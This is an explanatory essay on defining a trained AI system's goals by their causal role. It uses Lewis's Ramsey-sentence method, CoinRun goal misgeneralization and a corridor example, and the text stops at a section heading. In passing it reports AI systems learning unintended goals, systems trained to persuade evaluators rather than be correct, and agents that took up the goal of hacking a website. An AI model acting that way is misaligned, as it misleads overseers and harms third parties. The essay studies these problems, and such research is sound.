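# Defining an AI system's goals by their causal role, and whether such definitions can be tested

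## Why the word "goal" needs a definition for trained systems

In everyday speech, a goal is an outcome that someone is trying to bring about. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers apply the same word to the systems they train when they say that a game-playing program has the goal of reaching a coin, or that a software agent has the goal of booking a flight. A causal-role definition is meant to give the word an exact meaning in such cases. It defines a goal by what produces it, how it combines with the system's information about its surroundings, and what the system does as a result. Philosophers of mind developed this kind of definition for beliefs and desires, mostly in the last third of the twentieth century. It is an open question whether it also works for trained neural networks, and whether anyone could then check that a given network has a given goal.

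These systems act by a *policy*, a rule that takes in what the system has seen and done so far and returns its next action, or a probability for each action open to it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, writes this as π(*a* | *h*), the probability of action *a* given the history *h*. Engineers can write a policy by hand, such as a lift's rule to go to floor 4 when someone presses 4. A *learned policy* comes out of training. Engineers set up a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers (its weights), let it act, score the results, and run a procedure that shifts the weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and the score is the reward. Nobody writes down the finished rule, so an engineer who wants to know why a network turned left in a maze can't look up the line of code responsible,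 as they could for the lift.

Levine mentions an old reflex to say that software cannot have goals and that the goal belongs to the human operator. He thinks this is right for calculators and compilers, but it is harder to defend for learned policies, because what the system pursues can differ from what the humans asked for.

### Training objective, instruction and acquired goal

A learned policy may not have the goal its trainers rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the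 agent got through the new levels as competently as before, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

The reward was correct, since the network received it only for getting coins. But in training, "get the coin" and "go right" called for the same moves, and the network learned to go right. Here, placing the coins randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) replicated the result and also found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere in the level.

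The *training objective*, the formula by which trainers score behaviour, is therefore distinct from the *acquired goal*, a placeholder term, until there is a proper definition, for whatever outcome the finished system works towards when circumstances change. The training objective can also fail to capture what the developers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but not at producing correct answers.

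Systems that run on language models, which are networks trained to predict text and then trained further to be useful, also have an *instruction*, the text in the prompt that specifies their task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-OSS-20B to move across a grid to a goal square. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model always fetched the key it needed. In others, the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves that were not on a best route went towards the key. It reached the goal square in 98.9% of these runs, so it was plainly following the instruction, but the instruction doesn't account for everything it did. One could say that the model has a weak goal of collecting keys, or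 that it has a habit, perhaps absorbed from text in which keys open things, or that it plans routes badly when something eye-catching is nearby. Without a definition of "goal", it is hard to say how these descriptions differ.

The instruction a system receives is related to the goal it acquires. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, treats an agent's goals as generalisations from six sources: the training data, the examples and rewards used to align it, the rewards for tasks with checkable answers, the provider's standing instructions, the user's prompt and the environment. On this account, the prompt is one of several causes of the goal, and changing the prompt may well change the goal. Identifying the resulting goal still requires a further fact about the system.

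### What researchers want the word for

The word "goal" needs a definition partly because we use goals to explain what a system does. In Levine's example, the same delivery drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Goals explain actions only together with beliefs, so a drone with a harmless goal can still do harm. If its map mislabels a motorway as the delivery address, it will set the pizza down in traffic. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that it isn't enough to know which concepts are active in a system. It matters a good deal whether a system believes a war has broken out or has a war as its goal, but it represents a war in both cases.

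Researchers also want to predict what a system will do in untested situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in small mazes, each to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most of the agents were then trained on a second target. Brown and Young next placed each agent in mazes with two objects, 276 pairings in all, and recorded which one it reached first. Training had not specified how to choose between two objects, but the agents' choices were fairly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, fitted the scores on some of the pairings, and used them to predict which object the agent would favour in the rest. The predictions were right for about 90% of those held-out pairings. Features of the first target also still attracted agents to some extent after the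 second round of training, even when the second target lacked them, so the latest training objective is a poor guide to what an agent prefers.

These are toy mazes, and the scores summarise choices without showing what in the network produces them. But a short list of scores that predicts unseen choices gives people much of what they want from describing a system's goals.

The third use, and probably the most important for safety, is to distinguish systems that have behaved alike so far. Two CoinRun agents, one that goes for coins and one that goes right, could make the same moves and earn the same reward on the training levels, so no record of the training would distinguish them. When we say that they have different goals, we mean that they will behave differently once somebody moves the coin. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the general worry that reinforcement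 learning rewards an AI for what it does, while why it does it is largely unknown. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model*, an essay on how training shapes the motives of AI systems, discusses several rival hypotheses, including that powerful AIs might end up with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each of these motives would lead to behaviour that scores well in training, so a good score cannot show which one a system has.

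Saying that a system went right because its goal was to go right explains nothing if "its goal was to go right" only means that it went right. For the word "goal" to be useful, a claim about a system's goal has to imply something that could turn out to be false.

No agreed definition does this yet. Arghal and colleagues observe that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. Levine, writing in September 2026, after an incident in July of that year in which, as he puts it, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking a website, still lists precise definitions of *goal* and *belief* as something mathematics ought to supply. He offers two starting points. Economists represent a goal by a utility function *u*, which gives a number to every possible course of events, and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected *u*. Some theoretical neuroscientists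 represent it by a probability distribution *g* over observations, which is high for the observations the agent would like to receive. A creature whose *g* puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold "surprising", in the technical sense that *g* gives it a low probability, and puts on a coat. The two can be translated into each other: if the utility of a course of events is the sum of log *g*(*x*) over the observations *x* in it, then maximising expected utility is the same as minimising expected surprise. (The neuroscientists' version also places a separate value on gaining information.)

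Both formulas are exact and describe an ideal agent. Neither specifies which internal states of a particular trained network, if any, *u* or *g* stands for.

### A thermostat as a causal model

A simpler machine shows what it would take to connect the word to a mechanism. Suppose a thermostat controls a heater and checks the room once a minute. Four quantities matter besides the heater itself: the set point *S* that someone has chosen on the dial, the room temperature *T*, the sensor's reading *R*, and the temperature outside, *O*. Normally *R* equals *T*. The heater, *H*, is on (1) if *R* is below *S* and off (0) otherwise. The room then changes by

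$$T_{\text{next}} = T + aH - b(T - O),$$

where *a* is the warmth the heater adds in a minute and *b* says how fast heat leaks out through the walls. This is a *causal model*, a set of variables with a rule for each that fixes its value from the values of its direct causes. *S* and *O* get their values from outside the model.

An *intervention* sets one variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual causes, to see what changes. If someone turns a thermostat's dial from 18 to 21, the heater runs until the room reaches 21, provided the heater is strong enough. If they then press an ice pack against the sensor, the heater stays on while the room climbs well past 21. Intervening on the sensor's reading differs from observing it, because a low reading is normally evidence that the room is cold, but not when someone has used ice to lower it.

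Interventions like these show what the set point does in the system. The dial sets it, the device compares the temperature reading with it, and the heater runs until the two match. That pattern of causes and effects is its *role*. The thing that plays the role is its *realizer*, which may be the angle of a metal coil in an old thermostat and a number in a memory chip in a new one. Philosophers make the same distinction for states of mind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), pain is roughly the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to cause distress and wincing. Some kind of nerve activity might play that role in humans, and something in silicon might play it in a Martian.

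A thermostat's manufacturer built in the set point on purpose and can identify it. Nobody put a goal into the CoinRun agent, so one would have to find out whether any state of its network plays a role like the set point's, and if so, which one.

### Three answers to "what is a goal?"

One answer looks for the goal in *a pattern in behaviour*. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a definition of this sort by MacDermott and colleagues. It says that a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its choices well by assuming it is optimising for that outcome. On this definition, a mouse that keeps heading for the cheese has the goal of getting cheese, and we can tell this without looking inside the mouse. But Rajcic and Søgaard point out that if there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good, so the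 measure no longer distinguishes a mouse searching for cheese from one wandering about. Arghal and colleagues also note that a system may fail repeatedly because it lacks the ability, not the goal. A defender can reply that the pattern should include what the system *would* do in other mazes. This seems right, and it also distinguishes the two CoinRun agents, but it cannot distinguish two systems that would act alike in every maze and work differently inside.

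Others identify a goal with *an explicit inner representation*, a state of the network that stands for the outcome. Researchers can then look for it directly by training a second, smaller program to read the network's internal activity. But, as in Chalmers's example of the war, a system can represent an outcome because it expects it, fears it, or is only supposing it for the sake of argument. To count as a goal, the representation has to make the system act to bring the outcome about. With that condition added, the definition depends mostly on what the state does, and it is no longer obvious why the state has to be a representation at all.

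This report examines the definition of a goal as whatever state inside a system plays a certain causal role. Unlike the behavioural answer, this definition refers to the system's internals, but it leaves open what form the state takes. The state could be a single number or a pattern spread over thousands of weights. Philosophers write such definitions as a Ramsey sentence, which states that something exists that plays the roles a theory describes.

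Rajcic and Søgaard raise an objection that also applies here. It is unclear whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a measurement of it shows only how well a formal model fits the system. Interventions partly answer this objection. Swapping the cheese for bread, or feeding the mouse beforehand, rules out some of the candidate goals, but it is less clear that interventions could ever rule out all but one.

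A causal-role definition is also incomplete until it specifies the role. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper on agents that run on language models, makes this point about beliefs and desires. If the role consists only of dispositions to act and think in certain ways, such agents can have beliefs and desires, but if it comes from the detailed psychology of human beings, they may not. Similarly, if a goal is any state that fixes the value towards which a system pushes some quantity, a thermostat's set point is a goal. But Levine describes wiring the same thermostat to an air conditioner, so that when the room cools, the thermostat keeps the air conditioner running and the room gets colder still. The set point is therefore not a goal if a goal has to keep steering the system to the same outcome after a change like that.

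## Defining a theoretical term by the role it plays

Goals explain actions only together with beliefs, so a definition of "goal" by its role has to mention beliefs. But "belief" needs a definition too, and that definition will mention goals. The philosopher David Lewis extended a device of Frank Ramsey's to show how several such terms can be defined at once without circularity. He intended the method for new terms in any science, so it assumes nothing special about minds or machines.

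### Suspects known only by what they did

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, starts with a detective story. A detective tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z together plotted the murder of Mr Body. Seventeen years ago, X was Body's partner in the Ugandan gold fields. Last week, Y and Z met at a bar in Reading. On Tuesday night, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X then handed Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. When the bomb went off, X fired three shots into the study.

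The guests have never heard of X, Y or Z, and the detective doesn't explain the names, but they still follow his story. It describes three roles and gives a name to whoever filled each one, and the names have no other meaning. Lewis calls these names *T-terms* because a theory introduces them. Every other word in the story is an *O-term*, where O stands for "old", because the guests already understood it.

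Suppose the guests then discover that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people. They have to conclude that X is Plum, because X is whoever filled the first role and Plum filled it. For the same reason, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. Lewis thinks scientists also deduce that one thing is identical with another, such as light with electromagnetic radiation. Many philosophers at the time thought scientists chose to make such identifications to simplify the total theory.

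The three roles are defined partly in terms of one another. Part of being X, for example, is giving the pipe to Z. This isn't a problem, because the guests can check any three people against the whole story without first knowing which of them is Z.

### The Ramsey sentence

To put this generally, write the whole theory as one long sentence,

$$T(t_1, \dots, t_n),$$

where *t*₁ to *tₙ* are the T-terms and all the other words are O-terms. (This *T* is a theory and has nothing to do with the room temperature in the thermostat's equation.) Now replace each T-term with a variable. The result, *T*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*), is true of some series of *n* things and false of others. A series that it is true of is a *realization* of the theory, and its members are the realizers of the various roles. The *Ramsey sentence* states that there is at least one:

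$$\exists x_1 \dots \exists x_n \; T(x_1, \dots, x_n).$$

For the murder, it begins "There are three people such that the first was Body's partner in Uganda, and the second and third met at a bar in Reading", and continues to the end of the story. Lewis says the detective's message would have changed little if he had told the story this way from the start.

Ramsey developed the idea in *Theories* (1929), published after his death, through a small example. At each moment, someone sees blue, red or nothing. They also feel their eyes open and shut, and take steps forwards or backwards. Ramsey explains the sequence of experiences with a theory about three places in a ring. The first is always blue, the second alternates between blue and red, and the third changes colour by an unknown law. The T-terms here are the person's location, the colours of the places and whether the eyes are open.

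Ramsey then asked whether one could define these terms directly from the experiences. One can, but only with long, arbitrary definitions that list every possible case. The experiences consist of three quantities and the hidden world of five, so different hidden histories can fit the same experiences. Ramsey thought any useful theory would have more hidden quantities than visible ones. It is still easy to write down what the theory implies about the experiences, in what is effectively a Ramsey sentence: there are values for the hidden quantities that, together with the experiences, satisfy the theory.

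A theory and its Ramsey sentence have exactly the same consequences in O-terms. If a sentence containing only O-terms, such as "somebody fired into the study", follows from the theory, it also follows from the Ramsey sentence. When the Ramsey sentence is true, some series of things realizes the theory, and we can give its members the names *t*₁ to *tₙ*. The theory is then true under that assignment, and so is "somebody fired into the study". Since that sentence contains none of the names, it is true however we assign them. Conversely, the theory implies its Ramsey sentence, at least if the theory counts as false when one of its names stands for nothing, as Lewis assumes. So whatever follows from the Ramsey sentence also follows from the theory.

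Suppose one researcher claims that a network has a goal, and another claims only that it has some state with the causes and effects that the theory of goals describes. If they describe their results in O-terms, they make the same predictions, and no experiment could support one claim over the other.

In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis (1970) says that an O-term can be any word we already understand. Earlier philosophers of science often wanted O-terms to be words for what we can observe, but Lewis says he doesn't know of any separate part of the language for reporting observations. His later paper explicitly allows mathematical terms, "because" and "it is a law that". Allowing causal words makes it possible to define a term by its causal role. The detective can say that Body died because of something Z did, and a theory of goals can say that one state causes another.

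Keeping the ordinary meaning of "cause" fixed rules out many spurious realizers. To realize a causal role, a state has to stand in causal relations, not just other relations with the same abstract pattern. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis gives the same kind of answer to John Winnie's proof that scientific theories always have several realizations. Winnie let words like "bigger than" change their meaning when applied to theoretical entities, while Lewis keeps the meanings of all the O-terms fixed. Without some such restriction, a theory is far too easy to satisfy, which is roughly Newman's objection to Bertrand Russell.

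### Carnap's sentence and Lewis's change

The Ramsey sentence doesn't contain the T-terms, so it can't define them. Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, added a way to specify their meanings. According to Psillos (2000), in *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*, Carnap presented Ramsey's device as his own new idea at a conference in 1955. He later followed up a reference to Ramsey in an essay by Carl Hempel and found the idea in his own copy of Ramsey's book, in a passage he had underlined.

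The use he made of the device was new, though. The *Carnap sentence* of a theory is

$$\exists x_1 \dots \exists x_n \; T(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\supset\; T(t_1, \dots, t_n),$$

or "if anything realizes the theory, then *t*₁ to *tₙ* do". Together with the Ramsey sentence, it gives back the original theory. By itself it has no consequences in O-terms except logical truths, because we can make it true however the world turns out. If something realizes the theory, we attach the names to that. If nothing does, the "if" clause is false and the conditional is automatically true. Carnap concluded that a theory divides into a factual part, the Ramsey sentence, and a part that only fixes the use of its new words.

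*How to Define Theoretical Terms* broadly accepts this division but corrects the second part. When the theory has exactly one realization, Lewis agrees with the Carnap sentence that the T-terms name the members of that realization. When the theory has no realization, the Carnap sentence leaves open what the T-terms name, but Lewis holds that they name nothing. For example, chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and because nothing like it exists, we readily say that there is no phlogiston. When the theory has several realizations, the Carnap sentence attaches the T-terms to one of them without settling which, whereas Lewis holds that they again name nothing.

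This rule gives an explicit definition of every T-term. Using bold letters for a whole series of terms or variables, and ι for "the", Lewis writes

$$\mathbf{t} = \iota \mathbf{x}\, T(\mathbf{x}),$$

meaning that the T-terms name, in order, the members of the only series that realizes *T*. For a single term, the definition comes out like this: X is the person who, followed by some two others, makes up the only trio of whom the detective's story is true. The names Y and Z don't occur in it, so the apparent circle has gone.

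Carnap had also looked for explicit definitions, using an operator from the mathematician David Hilbert that selects an arbitrary thing that fits a description. Psillos explains that Carnap deliberately did not require a unique realization. He wanted to leave the meanings partly open so that physicists could narrow them later by adding postulates. Lewis replied that scientists seem to hope for unique realizations, and that he knew of no good reason why they shouldn't. Lewis may well be right about mature theories, but a theory of goals for trained systems is nowhere near mature, so Carnap's caution seems more sensible there.

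### From a role to a particular state

In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, the example closest to a trained network is a machine that nobody has opened yet. Someone explains its behaviour by laws of the form "when the machine is in state *i*, this input puts it into state *j* and produces that output". The names of the states are the T-terms. Later, engineers take the machine apart and give a complete account of how it works. If they can then show that certain mechanical states, and no others, obey the laws, it follows by logic alone that the states in the theory are those mechanical states.

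Someone who already accepts the theory, including Lewis's definitions, only needs to show that particular states fit the role, because the theory implies that exactly one set of states does. But researchers studying a trained network are usually still trying to find out whether it has any such states. They can't assume that only one set fits, so they also need evidence that no others do.

Such evidence is sometimes available. In another of Lewis's examples, biologists explain how the body regulates some process by positing hormones whose composition they don't know, each secreted by certain cells under certain conditions. To identify a hormone with a particular chemical, they have to rule out other chemicals in the same role, which they can do if they know that the gland secretes nothing else. For ordinary machines, Lewis relies on our knowing that only things like moving parts, currents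 and voltages affect the output. Researchers with access to a neural network have, in one sense, more complete information than in either of these cases, because they can read every weight and internal value. But a candidate for the role may be a pattern across any number of those values, and unlike the products of a gland, such patterns don't form a short list that researchers can work through.

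### Near misses and ties

Suppose the detective has one detail wrong, and Y actually went to the attic at 11:37. His story is then true of nobody, so under the strict rule X, Y and Z name nobody, which would be silly. Lewis therefore lets the names refer to the trio that comes closest to fitting the story, provided that it comes close enough and no other trio fits equally well. He calls such a trio a *near-realization*, and he regards this as the normal case in science, where theories are rarely exactly right.

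He doesn't provide a measure of nearness, and admits that the notion is hard to analyse. But *How to Define Theoretical Terms* suggests building in some tolerance by replacing the theory with a slightly weaker one that the near-realizers satisfy exactly. The 1972 paper does this for everyday psychology by requiring only that *most* of its claims be true, without specifying which. If a theory makes ten claims and the definition requires nine, a set of states qualifies by satisfying any nine.

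Ties are harder to deal with. Suppose the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and equally true of Green, White and Scarlet. Lewis is inclined to say that the story is then false and the names refer to nobody, because a role that two people occupy has no single occupant.

This seems right for a murder but less convincing for a machine. Suppose a thermostat has a memory chip, and the theory is that the dial fixes the value of some state and the heater runs because the sensor's reading is below that value. The number stored in the chip fits this description. But suppose the chip copies the number into a second location before each comparison. The copy fits too, since the dial fixes it through the original and the heater responds to it. The theory now has two realizations, so on Lewis's rule "set point" names nothing in this device. Yet hardly anyone would conclude from the extra copy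 that the thermostat has no set point.

One could add a clause, such as requiring the state to keep its value between comparisons, which the temporary copy may not do. Or one could treat the number and its copy as a single state that occurs in two places. Either would work for the thermostat. Neural networks pass information through many successive layers, so such ties are probably common in them, and a definition of "goal" should specify in advance how to handle ties.

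It isn't entirely clear whether Lewis changed his mind about ties. In *Humility and Constraints on O-Language*, Leuenberger (2010) takes Lewis to concede in a late paper, "Ramseyan Humility", that a theoretical term would lack a unique referent even if only the most fundamental properties were candidates. He notes that Lewis claimed not to be worried by this. But in a passage that Leuenberger quotes, Lewis still begins from "the unique actual realization" of the complete theory of our world, and then asks what *other* properties could have played the same roles. In 1970 he had already accepted that other things might have realized a good theory, and hoped only that it has one realization in fact. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Lewis on meaning and fundamental O-terms*, also finds the account based on unique realization in papers by Lewis from 1966 to about 2001. Lewis therefore seems to have kept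 the definition while worrying less about indeterminacy. It is less certain what he would finally have said about two actual realizers, like the number and its copy.

### Faithlessness, plenitude and scarcity

Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, defend Lewis's method and apply it to the physics of space and time. They also name three things that can go wrong when someone defines the terms of a puzzling subject using a better understood one.

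*Faithlessness* means that the definition does not match the meaning of the term. It may leave something out or add unrelated claims. Their example of the second fault is the definition of the whole numbers as sets. Ernst Zermelo and John von Neumann each proposed one. Mathematicians can derive all of arithmetic from either, but the number 1 is a member of the number 3 on von Neumann's definition and not on Zermelo's. Arithmetic can't be used to decide which is right, and the question itself seems odd. A definition of "goal" could leave out so much that every thermostat has goals, or it could add a requirement as human as disappointment at failure.

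Butterfield and Gomes allow a definition to depart a little from a term's usual meaning, as long as it picks out one thing for the purpose at hand and agrees with what we already hold true about that thing. This is probably the right standard for defining an AI system's goals too. Safety researchers don't need to capture everything people mean by "goal", provided that the states they pick out help predict what a system will do.

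*Plenitude* means that too many things fit. Butterfield and Gomes first use the word for a surplus of definitions and later for a surplus of realizers, and the second kind matters for goals. One can prune the candidates by adding requirements such as naturalness or simplicity, though these are hard to make precise. Or one can accept the surplus if the differences between the candidates don't matter, as is often the case in physics. A theory of geometry may have many realizations that differ only in the unit of length and the placing of the coordinate axes, and mathematicians can sometimes prove that these are the only differences. Butterfield and Gomes welcome this kind of plenitude, because a unique realization would force one arbitrary choice of units on everyone. Similarly, if we represent a goal by a utility function and double every number in it, the agent's choices stay the same, so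 it would be pointless to ask which of the two functions is the real one. The difference would matter if one candidate had the agent pursuing the coin and the other had it pursuing the right-hand wall.

*Scarcity* means that nothing fits the role, as with phlogiston. One may then give up the term, or look for something that fits the role closely enough to deserve the name. The CoinRun agent might be a case of scarcity if its network contained only many separate habits, each tied to some feature of the screen, and no state that played anything like the role of a goal.

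*How to Define Theoretical Terms* points out that a stronger theory is less likely to have several realizations but more likely to have none. Each clause added to the role of a goal, perhaps to exclude thermostats or redundant copies, is another condition that a real network can fail to meet.

### The definition and the realization claim

Suppose a research group writes out a role for goals and defines a system's goal as the state that plays it. No experiment on a network could show that this definition is false. Lewis's definitions, like the Carnap sentence, have no consequences in O-terms except logical truths, and they hold whether or not anything realizes the theory. For example, we know what phlogiston would have been even though it doesn't exist. If the group tested a hundred networks and found no state with the right causes and effects, they would learn that these networks have no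 goals in the defined sense.

What the group can test is the *realization claim*, the factual claim that a particular system contains states that play the roles. For a system *s*, one can write it as

$$\exists!\,(x_1, \dots, x_n)\; T(x_1, \dots, x_n, s),$$

where ∃! means "there is exactly one". The theory now mentions the system, because the state that plays the role may differ from one system to the next. Butterfield and Gomes quote a comparison of Lewis's with a lottery, in which the winning number is 17 one week and 137 another, although "the winning number" means the same in both. Applied to the CoinRun agent, the realization claim implies that certain changes inside the network would have certain effects on what the agent does. If they don't, the claim is false.

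Unlike "X" in the detective's story, "goal" already has a usual meaning, and whether a definition captures that meaning is also a factual question, to be answered with evidence about speakers rather than networks. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* describes such a test for Lewis's proposal about ties. The experimenter convinces people that a theory has two realizations and sees whether they call it false, as Lewis predicts, or true, as Carnap's account implies. If they can't decide, ordinary usage favours neither account, and the two are rival proposals for refining the language. The group can avoid the issue by stipulating a technical sense of "goal", as long as they keep to that sense when they announce their results.

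The stipulation is only as clear as the list of claims that belong to it. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, says the main puzzle about such definitions is that nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions belong to them. Suppose the group's theory of goals makes six claims, and they find a state in a network that satisfies five. They could say, without contradicting the evidence, that the network has no goal, that the sixth claim was a mistaken belief about goals and never part of the definition, or that five out of six is near enough.

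The same thing happens when a theory changes over time. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis considers defining T-terms by the currently accepted version of the theory, so that their meanings keep changing, or by the original version, so that they now name whatever comes nearest to fitting it. He thinks either option is defensible, though each has drawbacks, and doesn't choose between them. The choice may not matter much to a historian of physics, but a laboratory that can revise its definition of "goal" after each failed test never has to admit that a system lacks one. To prevent this, the researchers have to write down the role before the experiment and decide which clauses a state can fail to satisfy and still count as a goal.

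## Writing out the causal role of a goal

To apply Lewis's method to a trained system, someone first has to write down a theory of goals, clause by clause. The theory can be short for a simplified version of CoinRun in which the agent makes a single choice. The agent starts in the middle of a corridor of five cells, with a coin at one end, and goes left or right until it reaches an end. In training, the coin was always at the right end and the agent earned a reward for getting it, so it learned to go right.

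Let the *layout* be the side the coin is on, and the *move* the direction the agent takes. An experimenter can choose the layout and watch the move, so both words are O-terms. The theory adds two T-terms for states inside the agent, a *map state* B and a *target state* G:

1. The layout causes the map state. When the coin is on the left, B has one value, and when the coin is on the right, it has another. The layout does not affect G.
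2. B and G together cause the move, and the layout affects the move only through B.
3. G has a possible value, "coin", at which the agent goes to whichever side B shows the coin on.
4. G has another possible value, "end", at which the agent goes right whatever B shows.

These clauses specify the effects of two kinds of intervention. Changing B while G stays at "coin" makes the agent turn towards the coin's new place on its map, so its direction changes but its target stays the same. Changing G from "coin" to "end" while B stays at "coin on the left" makes the agent turn round and head for the right end instead. Changing B while G is at "end" has no effect on the move, because the right end is on the right in both maps.

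To get the Ramsey sentence, replace B and G with variables *x* and *y*, and their values with variables too. Write ℓ and *r* for left and right, *x*[ℓ] for the value *x* takes when someone puts the coin on the left, and *M*[*a*, *c*] for the move the agent would make if someone set *x* to *a* and *y* to *c*. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\exists x\,\exists y\,\exists x_\ell\,\exists x_r\,\exists y_c\,\exists y_e:\quad
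& x[\ell]=x_\ell,\quad x[r]=x_r,\quad y[\ell]=y[r]\in\{y_c,y_e\},\\
& M[x_\ell,y_c]=\ell,\quad M[x_r,y_c]=r,\\
& M[x_\ell,y_e]=r,\quad M[x_r,y_e]=r,
\end{aligned}
$$

and the layout makes no difference to the move while *x* and *y* stay fixed. The words "map", "target" and "goal" have gone. If exactly one pair of states fits, the agent has the coin as its goal when *y* has the value *y_c*, and the right end when *y* has the value *y_e*.

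### Three machines that go right

Training could have produced any of three mechanisms. The *coin planner* has a map state and a target state, with the target set to "coin". The *end planner* has the same parts, with the target set to "end". The *reflex* runs the motor that moves it right, and its camera has no influence on the motor.

| Mechanism | Coin on the right | Coin on the left | Coin on the left, but map or camera reading set to "right" | Coin on the left, target state switched |
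|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin planner | right | left | right | right |
| End planner | right | right | right | left |
| Reflex | right | right | right | no target state to switch |

All three machines earn full reward in training. Moving the coin to the left distinguishes the coin planner, but the end planner and the reflex still behave alike. They also behave alike when we alter what they register about the coin. In this corridor, only an intervention on the target state distinguishes the end planner from the reflex.

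Suppose the reflex stores the word "right" in a memory cell, and overwriting this with "left" makes it go left. The cell fails clause 3, even though overwriting it looks like giving the reflex a new target, because no value of the cell makes the reflex's move depend on where the coin is. A looser theory, requiring only that a change in G change where the agent goes, would count the cell as a goal.

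Clause 3 may also exclude too much. A programmer could write an end planner that looks up the right end on its map and goes there, and that cannot head for anything else. It has no state with a "coin" value, so it has no goal under the definition, although it plans its route just as the other planners do. One could accept that result or allow interventions on the program as well as on its passing states. For a neural network, this means deciding whether a goal may be a pattern in the weights, which stay fixed after training, or must be a pattern in the activations, the values the network computes as it runs. A goal acquired in training is presumably stored in the weights in some form, so a definition restricted to activations could miss it.

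The end planner's map also never affects its behavior in this corridor. Training there would do nothing to preserve such a map, and a network that learned to go right would probably be more like the reflex. But the real CoinRun agent had to get past enemies and obstacles, so it must have detected at least some of its surroundings.

### Why goals and beliefs need a joint definition

The theory has to describe the target state and the map state together, because the effect of each depends on the value of the other. Suppose we defined the target state alone, as the state that makes the agent go to the coin. A coin planner whose faulty camera shows the coin on the wrong side wouldn't fit this definition, because it still has the coin as its target but walks away from it, following a wrong map. Nor can we define the map state alone, as the state that makes the agent go left when the coin is on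 the left, since the end planner has a map and never goes left.

For the same reason, an observer learns little from a single move. Two possible maps and two possible targets make four combinations, and the agent goes right in three of them. If it goes right, the observer can rule out only the combination in which the target is the coin and the map shows the coin on the left.

Clause 1 identifies each value of the map state by the layout that normally produces it, and this matters for goals too. Without the clause, if "avoid the coin" were allowed as a target, we could describe the coin planner as an agent that avoids the coin but has a map showing the coin on the wrong side, and this description would fit every move it makes.

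### Everyday psychology, decision theory or a theory of the network

The corridor theory is an invented example. A theory of a real system needs a source for its clauses, and the choice of source affects which systems count as having goals.

Lewis took the theory for human minds from everyday psychology. Most people would agree that someone who wants a thing usually does what they think will get it, gives up if they think it impossible, is pleased to get it, and can say what they want. The coin planner does only the first of these, so it would probably fail even if the definition required only most of them. An agent that runs on a language model would do better, since it can say what its goal is. But it learned to talk about goals from human writing, and might do so whether or not it had the rest of the role.

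Decision theory replaces the map with probabilities and the target with utilities, so goals come in degrees. Suppose the agent gives probability *p* to the coin being on the left. It values the coin at 1 and reaching the right end at *w*. Going left then has an expected utility of *p*, and going right has (1 − *p*) + *w*, so the agent goes left when

$$p > \frac{1+w}{2}.$$

The coin planner is the case where *w* = 0, and it goes left whenever that side is more likely to have the coin. With *w* = 0.6, the agent goes left only if it is over 80% sure the coin is there. With *w* at 1 or above, it always goes right. An agent can therefore have both goals at once, in different strengths, which the simpler theory didn't allow.

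Goals and beliefs still have to be defined together. Suppose an experimenter tells the agent the odds and finds that it switches at 80%. The agent could believe the stated odds and have a *w* of 0.6, or it could care only about the coin and distrust the experimenter, so that it is still only 50% confident in left after hearing "80% left".

Decision theory also needs an extra condition before it can define a goal's causal role. Levine sets out the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, it behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function. Because the theorem concerns only preferences and not the mechanism behind them, even the reflex fits, since it acts as if it gave the right end a utility of 1 and everything else 0. To exclude the reflex, the definition must also require that the probabilities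 and utilities correspond to separate internal states, and that someone could change either without changing the other.

The third option is to write the clauses in terms of a scientific theory of the network. For example, one clause might be that a particular group of activations holds the target and a particular later layer compares it with the map. Such clauses are precise and easy to test, but they may fit only one design, so that two systems built differently could never share a goal, however alike they were otherwise. And if researchers wrote the clauses by describing what they had already found in the network, it would be no surprise that the network satisfied them. For safety purposes, a version of decision theory with the extra clause about separate states seems the best of the three, because it applies to many designs and still includes claims about what is inside them.

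### Fitting a decision algorithm to a brain

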